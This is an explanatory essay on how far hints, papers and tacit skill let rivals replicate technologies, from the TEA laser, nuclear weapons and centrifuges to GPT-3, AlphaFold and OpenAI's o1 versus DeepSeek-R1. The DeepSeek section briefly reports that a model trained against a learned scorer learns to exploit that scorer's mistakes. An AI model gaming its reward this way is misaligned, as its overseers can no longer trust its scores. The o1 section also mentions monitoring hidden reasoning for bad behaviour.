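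The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of a missing detail. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire is. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work. A builder who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

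Other descriptions overstated the precision needed. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins thought the laboratory that couldn't make the precise electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by working with others.

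Some of what looked like tacit knowledge in 1971 could have been written down, but nobody had noticed it yet. Once somebody realises that the length of the wire matters, one sentence is enough to pass it on. Later articles could include such details, and one gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow that article still began by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

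Collins admitted that the TEA laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument. The field was so new that scientists could not have picked up the skills as students. The case also doesn't show that ideas are easy to come by, since a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a more complicated version but had apparently not thought of the simpler design.

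In a later case, replication took much longer. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reported that Western laboratories had only just repeated 20-year-old Russian measurements of the quality factor (Q) of sapphire. He attributed the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial, said the failures to repeat the measurements also made the two sides distrust each other. It called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

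### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, in an article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They argued that making the weapons takes skills that people learn from each other, as well as knowledge of the physics. If nobody practised those skills for about two generations, the skills might die out. A government that later wanted the weapons back would still have the documents, but it would have to reinvent much of the rest. MacKenzie and Spinardi were disputing the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is public.

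Part of their evidence was that the first designers had badly underestimated the work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had been in engineering.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations, and that knowing when to trust one took judgement. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One experienced designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

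The third kind of evidence was the time that later programmes took.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of an American bomb, from Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
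| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Limited Soviet information |

No later atomic bomb programme was faster than the first. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb, and the British had people who had helped to design it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Klaus Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments his team had to do.

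These figures are hard to interpret, though, because they include the time each country needed to produce nuclear material, which may have been most of the total, and because the United States could spend far more than the others. As far as anyone knows, every later country's first test also worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this counts against a strong version of their argument. The designers they interviewed also had a reason to stress judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that judgement depends on tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

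The Nth Country Experiment suggests that newcomers can produce a workable design on paper in about three person-years, but the participants never had to build it.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came closer to testing whether money can make up for missing skill. It began in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but had not built a weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people. However, an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply the nuclear material, so lack of skill can't explain the whole delay.

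MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a government starting again would know nuclear weapons were possible, could hire people from nuclear power and other industries, and might be satisfied with a crude weapon. They therefore thought uninvention would also require strict control of nuclear material and governments that no longer wanted the weapons.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, Dennis concluded more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge probably wouldn't stop a weapons programme, but would make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also pointed out that equipment can replace skill. Biologists who wanted to copy DNA by PCR once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but now they buy a machine and learn to use it.

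Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still lists the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. This is easier to defend than the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, because it requires only that rebuilding them would be slow.

### Centrifuges in twenty countries

The history of gas centrifuges seems to be a counterexample. These fast-spinning machines separate out the part of uranium that is useful for power stations or weapons. Governments have tried for decades to stop the technology spreading. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied its development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help.

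*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the count at 13 of the 20 states without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14, but uses a slightly different criterion, counting countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources".

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The wartime American plant, which used a different process, had employed some 12,000 people at its peak.

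The United States tested how hard centrifuges were to build. It had abandoned them during the war because they kept breaking down. The Soviet Union later solved this problem with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which published declassified American studies. One of these scientists, Gernot Zippe, described the Soviet machine to American officials in 1957, then spent two years reproducing the work at the University of Virginia. The government then gave the Soviet design to a contractor, Union Carbide. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people could make all the parts and had a group of connected centrifuges running.

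This was fast, but Union Carbide had a design already known to work, and Zippe had brought his experience to the United States in person. The result therefore shows how quickly a skilled company can build from a good design, but not how long it would take to find one.

In 1964 Union Carbide also estimated how many years various countries would need to produce material for a weapon.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With some knowledge of it |
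|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | about 9 | about 7 |
| Non-industrial | not possible | about 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

According to these rough forecasts, knowing something about the American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate one two. The industrial country would still need another five years, and a non-industrial one could do nothing with the information unless it also got advisers and equipment.

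Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The necessary engineering and manufacturing tools were state of the art in the 1950s, and modern technology has moved well beyond them. He concluded that governments should focus on why states want nuclear weapons. He did not want to abolish technology controls, which still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges. As Jenkins explains, controls also slow states down, because they have to develop the machines themselves and deal with the problems that arise.

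Kemp thought that one difficulty remained, which was knowing how to run a research and development programme. A country can't import this skill the way it can import equipment. Their own institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

Collins and Kemp can both be right, because people can relearn missing skills, and relearning takes less time as ordinary industry improves. Suppose a written method leaves out ten skills, and a team needs six months of trial and error to learn each one. In 1960 the team would need five years. If by 1990 local factories have taught workers seven of those skills, or if machines that replace those skills are on sale, a new team using the same written method needs only 18 months.

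This is also a problem for the uninvention argument. Precise machining and electronics would not die out if weapons laboratories closed, because other industries use them every day. If Kemp is right, the control of nuclear material that MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted would also be hard to maintain. However, Kemp studied how countries make the material, not how they design weapons. Fewer people outside the laboratories use the skills needed for weapons design, so those skills could still fade.

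### What imitation costs in industry

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost of imitating 48 ordinary new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. If the chocolate maker spent $10 million and five years on its heat-proof bar, an average imitator would spend about $6.5 million and take about three and a half years.

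Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either less than 40% of the innovator's or more than 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield and his colleagues explained that in these cases the innovator often had know-how from making related products, and that this know-how was not disclosed in patents and was hard for rivals to get.

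The costs behind the 65% figure include building a plant, starting production and launching the product. An imitator has to pay for these however much it knows, so the other 35% doesn't measure how much of the difficulty lies in the idea. A company that already owns a suitable factory would save more. The imitators could also see that the product worked, and could often buy one and study it, so these figures can't separate the value of a hint from the value of reverse engineering.

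### GPT-3, a method that was mostly public

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It kept the weights private, but its paper described the model's design, training process and main settings, so a rival had most of the recipe. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, examines what happened next. Cottier did most of the research in 2022, drawing on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and contact with about 30 experts.

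Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 came 23 months after the paper, in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. Cottier counted the two models as equally good, though OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. OPT-175B was also the first model of that quality to become widely available, although researchers had to apply for the weights.

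GPT-3's seven-month lead would have looked like 19 months to outsiders, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. Cottier also estimated that OpenAI had delayed its own paper by four months, so the lead was about 11 months if counted from when that paper could have been ready.

However, matching GPT-3 was easier than the 23 months suggest. Several companies could evidently build a similar model well before anyone chose to release one. Cottier found nine other models that preceded OPT-175B and were similar to GPT-3 in design and training compute, including Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind and PaLM from Google. Their developers had not set out to replicate GPT-3, and none made the weights widely available.

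### Compute, talent and publicity

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people with the right expertise. He was 85% confident that every similar model publicly produced in the two years after GPT-3 had involved a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, partly because many of the ideas were public.

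His estimates for the original and the replica were these:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The replica's compute cost about an eighth as much as the original's, a much larger saving than Mansfield and his colleagues found for the average product. The published method doesn't explain all of the saving, because the rest of the industry had improved in the meantime, as it had with centrifuges. Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and developers had released free software for training large models. The estimates are also rough, and Cottier thought GPT-3's total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

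Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million. On the same estimate, a developer with about $10 million could afford mistakes and inefficient training, and would need only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models.

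He also estimated how much particular pieces of the method helped replicators. Publishing all the settings for a model like GPT-3 saved a replicator about 8% of the compute cost, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research group, used GPT-3's published settings for its own model and probably saved about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent.

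Cottier ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the biggest help, above donated compute and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers they needed but, according to Cottier, had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Seeing GPT-3 work gave them the idea they were missing. It made little difference to a university that had the GPT-3 paper but no chips.

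The publicity probably didn't save the strongest companies much time. Cottier's best guess was that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier work on how models improve with size, someone else would have discovered one or the other within about six months. His range was one to 18 months, so the estimate is weak evidence for any particular figure.

EleutherAI is the main disputed case. It set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier counted this as an unsuccessful replication attempt. The objection is that EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 but chose not to, in which case its smaller model is not evidence that the task was beyond an independent group. But EleutherAI depended on a cloud computing company for free compute, so it is hard to separate what it wanted to build from what the company would support. Either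 way, only one explicit replication attempt had succeeded by late 2022, which is too few to show how long replication usually takes.

### The same obstacles in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 neither obstacle matters much to someone who wants a model as good as GPT-3, because better ones are free to download, but both still matter to anyone trying to match the newest models. The developers that come close, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, are companies with large teams and budgets, much as Cottier found in 2022. They also come close faster. *Beyond the Binary* gives a lag of "only a few months", compared with 23 months for GPT-3, although distillation may explain part of the difference.

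In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less, and they now keep most of their training methods secret. A company trying to match a new model therefore has less published information to work from, and may have to work out the method as well as pay for the chips.

Skill may be getting easier to obtain. In the contest to improve quantum circuits, AI agents quickly implemented and refined the key idea once Schrottenloher published it. Agents that can do the same for training methods would let a company manage with fewer experienced engineers. But agents need compute, so a company without enough chips would still be at a disadvantage.

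## AI methods rebuilt from talks, charts and blog posts

Rivals who wanted to match GPT-3 could read most of the method in OpenAI's paper. In other cases, AI companies have announced a result months before publishing the method, or without ever publishing it, so outsiders had only a talk, a few charts or a blog post to work from.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent 50 years trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years they test their programs in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of the 14th contest announced that AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, had reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which meant its predictions were about as accurate as many laboratory measurements.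 DeepMind outlined its method in a blog post and a short talk to the other contestants, but did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come second, and started building a similar program from the outline. Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate Prediction of Protein Structures and Interactions Using a Three-Track Neural Network*, listed five ideas that DeepMind had presented:

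- give the network the full set of related protein sequences, instead of statistics calculated from them
- use *attention*, which lets the network relate parts of the chain that are far apart
- pass information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between pairs of amino acids
- adjust the three-dimensional coordinates directly at the end, with a type of network that treats a rotated molecule as the same molecule
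- train the whole system at once, from the final coordinates back to the input

These were all direction hints from the holder of the method. Baker's group tried several designs based on them and got the best results after adding a third track that kept the three-dimensional coordinates in use throughout. They called the program RoseTTAFold and posted a draft of their paper on 15 June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement. They described its accuracy as "approaching" AlphaFold 2's, and the program clearly beat their own second-place entries.

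The final versions of both teams' papers came out on the same day in July, so readers could compare the methods. Baker's group had the general plan right but differed on some important parts. For the fourth idea they used an existing type of network, while DeepMind invented its own. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 partly on the model's own most confident predictions. Baker's group attributed some of the remaining gap to computing power. They had to train on short pieces of each protein because their chips ran out of memory, and DeepMind had spent days of computing time on single proteins during the contest.

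This case shows how much a well-prepared team can do with a good outline, but not how long the team would have needed with only the contest scores.

DeepMind published a detailed paper in May 2024 on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but withheld the code and weights. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Four months later, Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, and reported a 77% success rate on a test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another such model, Boltz-1, with its training code in November 2024, a few days after DeepMind made AlphaFold 3's code available to academics. Both teams could read how AlphaFold 3 worked, so their models are better evidence about replicating a published method, as with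 GPT-3, than about reconstructing a hidden one.

### What OpenAI showed with o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model called o1. Before answering a question, the model writes a *chain of thought*, a long passage in which it works through the problem. OpenAI did not publish a technical paper on the training, but Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* lists several blog posts, a safety report and documentation for customers. From these, outsiders could learn a good deal:

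- The general approach. In the safety report, OpenAI (2024) described training the models with "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought".
- How performance improved. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. In one, accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and in the other with more time spent thinking.
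- Test scores. The full o1 model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, in the same table of results.
- Sample reasoning. OpenAI printed o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems.
- How long the chains could be. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out that OpenAI advised customers to allow about 25,000 tokens for reasoning.

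OpenAI's researchers also gave interviews, including one published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in which they discussed how the model went back and corrected itself when it had more time to think.

OpenAI did not disclose which reinforcement learning algorithm it used, how it scored the model's attempts, what problems it trained on, or how much computing the training took. In ordinary use, customers saw only a summary of the chain of thought, although they paid for every token of it. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor the model's uncensored reasoning for signs of bad behaviour as its reasons for hiding the full chain. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training models on the reasoning, and expected other laboratories to replicate the results anyway.

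### Wrong turns

The announcement ruled out many explanations of o1's scores, such as a larger model or a cleverly worded prompt. But there are many ways to apply reinforcement learning to a chain of thought. Three months later, *o1 a technical primer* discussed four hypotheses that other researchers had put forward:

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker looks at the final answers, and the model learns from the attempts that pass.
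2. A second model scores every step of the reasoning, and the first model learns from those scores.
3. The system explores a tree of possible next steps, as the Go program AlphaGo explores possible moves.
4. The model learns from examples in which it makes a mistake and then corrects it.

If these were the only possibilities and were equally likely, a searcher would have needed only 2 more bits of information to choose between them. The primer's author thought OpenAI had leaked enough to narrow the possibilities tightly, and expected o1 did not use an explicit search.

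Many people made other guesses. A week after the release, Friedland (2024) reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on reasoning steps written by people. Step-by-step scoring was another natural guess, because OpenAI researchers had published a well-known paper on it in 2023, with a set of 800,000 scored steps. *OpenAI o1*, an online guide, compared the model's training to AlphaGo's tree search. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built trees of reasoning steps in its first attempt to replicate o1, and researchers at Alibaba used tree search in a model called Marco-o1.

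One published score may have led readers to guess that a scoring model was central to o1's method. OpenAI reported that o1 reached 93% on AIME when a "learned scoring function" picked the best of 1,000 answers, but OpenAI had used that function only to choose among finished answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both step-by-step scoring and tree search, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) it explained why it gave up on them. With step-by-step scoring, its researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was right. When a model does the scoring, the model in training also learns to exploit its mistakes. Tree search failed because a text has far more possible next words than a board game has legal moves. When the researchers limited how far the search could branch, it often ended at a mediocre solution. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished answers, and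 that model was hard to train.

DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove the approaches could not work. OpenAI has not published o1's method, so it could have used one of them, but a rival could match o1 without them. Few companies publish their failures, and DeepSeek probably saved other groups months of work by doing so.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. The finished model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, after 130 days, with its weights and a paper describing the training. Its scores compare with OpenAI's September figures as follows:

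| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

R1 improved on GPT-4o by more than o1 did in mathematics, and by about 78% as much as o1 did in science. The Decoder's *DeepSeek's latest R1 model matches OpenAI's o1 in reasoning benchmarks* reports that the version of o1 OpenAI released in December was slightly ahead of R1 on general knowledge and science.

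DeepSeek began with a *base model*, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. It first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero in a simple way:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics or a programming task with tests.
2. Have it write 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Score each attempt by fixed rules. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Nobody scores the reasoning itself.
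4. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the better attempts and less likely to write the worse ones.
5. Repeat this for 10,400 rounds, with 32 problems in each.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

The fourth step uses an algorithm called *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. The model needs to know how good an attempt was compared with what it usually manages on that problem. Earlier algorithms trained a second, equally large model to predict this. GRPO uses the other attempts at the same problem instead. If the rewards for a group of attempts are r₁, r₂ and so on, the *advantage* of attempt *i* is

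Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers it for the tokens in the others. If two of the four attempts had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the others, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

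R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages. It collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them more clearly, and trained the base model on a few thousand of them. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it trained the model on about 600,000 correct solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It finished with more reinforcement learning, partly to make the model helpful and safe. These stages made R1 a much better assistant but improved its mathematics only slightly, as R1-Zero was already within two points of R1's score on AIME.

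DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it did not get the algorithm from OpenAI's announcement. But the February version differed from R1-Zero's training in several ways. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on worked solutions, scored the attempts with a trained model instead of fixed rules, and cut each attempt off at 1,024 tokens, compared with 32,768 and later 65,536 for R1-Zero. The reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain.

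OpenAI's hints would most clearly have suggested the change to the length limit. Anyone who had seen the chart of accuracy against thinking time, or the advice to allow 25,000 tokens, had good reason to try much longer attempts. The training chart would also have encouraged a team to continue for thousands of rounds when progress was slow. DeepSeek has not published when or why it made these changes, so the hints may only have confirmed what it was already doing.

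### What R1's paper left out

With R1's paper and weights in hand, other groups still had trouble repeating the training. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong measured how much was missing. DeepSeek had reported that its method brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, to 47% on AIME. The researchers trained the same base model with ordinary GRPO and reached only 30%. They then added five techniques, one after another:

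| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit, instead of marking them wrong | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38% |
| Add a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long attempts count for more | 42% |
| Replace problems that the model always or never solves | 50% |
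| DeepSeek's own result | 47% |

The base model started near zero, so the published algorithm alone recovered a little under two thirds of DeepSeek's improvement. The rest came from details that each take a sentence or two to describe, like the length of the wire in the TEA laser. The last technique follows from the GRPO formula, because a group of answers with equal rewards has no effect on training. As the model improves, more problems produce such groups, and a team that doesn't replace them wastes much of its computing.

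The *DAPO* researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and a later version of DeepSeek's paper supports that suspicion for at least one detail. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model is slow to adopt unusual ideas. The *DAPO* researchers raised the upper limit to 28%. The revised *DeepSeek-R1*, released during peer review, discloses that the limit was set at 10, or 1,000%, for part of R1's training, and warns that a low value could harm performance. The *DAPO* team had already found by experiment that a higher limit was better, though its increase was much smaller.

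The gap between 30% and 47% reflects more than what the paper omitted. The *DAPO* team trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, while DeepSeek also used programming and science. More careful tuning might have improved the starting result, and the gain from each technique probably depends on the order in which the team added them. Even so, a capable team with the algorithm's name, its formula and the same base model at first fell well short of DeepSeek's score. By March 2025, two months after R1's release, it had passed that score using half as many training steps.

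### Whether DeepSeek worked it out independently

On 28 January 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew the secret, as Gidney did when he made his statement about the quantum circuits, but Chen knew much less about what DeepSeek's staff had read or tried. His statement is therefore good evidence that the methods were similar, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek found its method independently.

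At about the same time, OpenAI was claiming that DeepSeek had used distillation, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This claim and the earlier statement could both be true.

OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which made distillation harder, but Fortune noted that the step-by-step answers customers could see might still be enough to help train a rival. The group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University provided some evidence for this in November 2024, when it reported that a model it had trained on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1 beat o1-preview on AIME. The group worried that such shortcuts would stop researchers from learning how to build reasoning models themselves.

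When the journal *Nature* reviewed its paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025). It acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Outsiders still can't check DeepSeek's account because the company did not publish its training data.

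The outside replications are better evidence because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' results suggested the method was good enough without them. *DAPO*, one such result, shows that distillation from o1 was probably unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek did without it.

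DeepSeek also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 outputs existed. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. That improvement can't have come from o1, but 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so OpenAI's outputs could still have helped the larger model.

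This method depends heavily on what the base model already knows. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* that the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 1%, this falls to 15%, and at 0.1%, to less than 2%. DeepSeek first tried two smaller models, which showed no real improvement on AIME, and got good results only after moving to larger ones.

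The method works only with a good enough base model, so the OpenAI text in the base model's training data may have helped by improving its guesses at the start. This requirement may also explain why several companies succeeded at about the same time, since a number of them had a good enough base model by late 2024. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 and reported that it too had managed without tree search or step-by-step scoring. The two companies had presumably read the same announcements and research papers, so their work wasn't fully independent, but neither could have copied the other's paper.

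On the evidence so far, DeepSeek most likely reconstructed the method from hints and had little left to work out. It already had the algorithm, a strong base model and experience with mathematics before o1-preview came out. It learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would work well if scaled far enough. Distillation may have improved DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek could not have learned from it how to train one.

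### Whether OpenAI gave the method away

People were still arguing in 2026 about how much OpenAI's announcement had revealed. In June, *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) argued that little about the method had still been secret. Researchers had been asking models to write out their steps since early 2022. That year, others trained a model on its own correct solutions, and DeepMind compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, another group reported that extra thinking time could help a model beat one 14 times larger. On this view, OpenAI's contribution was to combine these parts on a large scale and sell the result as a product.

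Others think the release itself helped rivals a great deal. Some argue in online discussions that competitors learned more from using the model than from reading the blog post. They also suggest that most companies had not tried hard before, because they did not know how good the results would be. Rumours about such a project at OpenAI had circulated since November 2023 without setting off a similar rush.

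The timing fits the second view better. The parts had been public for between one month and two and a half years, but the rival models all came out within a few months of each other. DeepSeek's preview and Alibaba's QwQ appeared in November 2024, a Google model in December, Kimi k1.5 and R1 in January, and models from xAI and Anthropic in February 2025. If the published research had been enough, at least one company besides OpenAI would probably have released such a model before September. But some of the rivals had surely started work before then, and the last part became public only in August, so the announcement can't be the only cause.

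OpenAI had named the general approach behind o1, and four other developers had working models by the day R1's paper came out, so *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* goes too far when it also argues that outsiders had no view of o1's training until then. R1's paper mattered more to groups that were less well prepared, because it gave them a confirming hint about which of the four hypotheses was good enough. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's training at only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A company that already had a base model could therefore probably afford to try many variations, though these figures leave out at least some of the cost of research and failed experiments.

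The essay is more sceptical that R1-Zero learned to reason from nothing. It cites findings that base models sometimes correct themselves before any reinforcement learning, and an experiment in which even random rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 21 points, compared with 29 for real rewards. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has, then rivals had less to discover than it seemed in September 2024. They needed to know that the abilities were there and that simple rewards could bring them out.

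The 130 days understate OpenAI's lead, as lead times counted from an announcement usually do. If the project in the 2023 rumours was an early form of o1, OpenAI had the main idea by about the middle of that year, roughly 18 months before R1. Most of that lead came before the public announcement, as it did with Google's quantum circuits.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1's training because fixed rules can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students, has six problems, most of which require proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Both published the proofs but not the methods. OpenAI mentioned progress in general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more thinking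 time. Google said its model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel.

Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported five correct solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that anyone could already use. They had the model write a proof, criticise it and repair the faults, over and over. In their first version, they also gave the model hints, telling it to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another.

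DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had trained one model to find faults in proofs, added a check that the faults were real, and then rewarded a proof-writing model for proofs that passed. It also reported solving five of the six problems, but the problems and solutions had been public for four months by then, so the test was less strict than the one in July.

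DeepSeek had replicated the result, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can say whether it used the same method. The two companies' hints were vaguer than those about o1, yet DeepSeek took almost exactly as long as it had with o1. This time it already knew how to train a reasoning model, so it could concentrate on the one part that R1 lacked, a reliable way to score a proof.

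## Experiments that give AI agents graded hints

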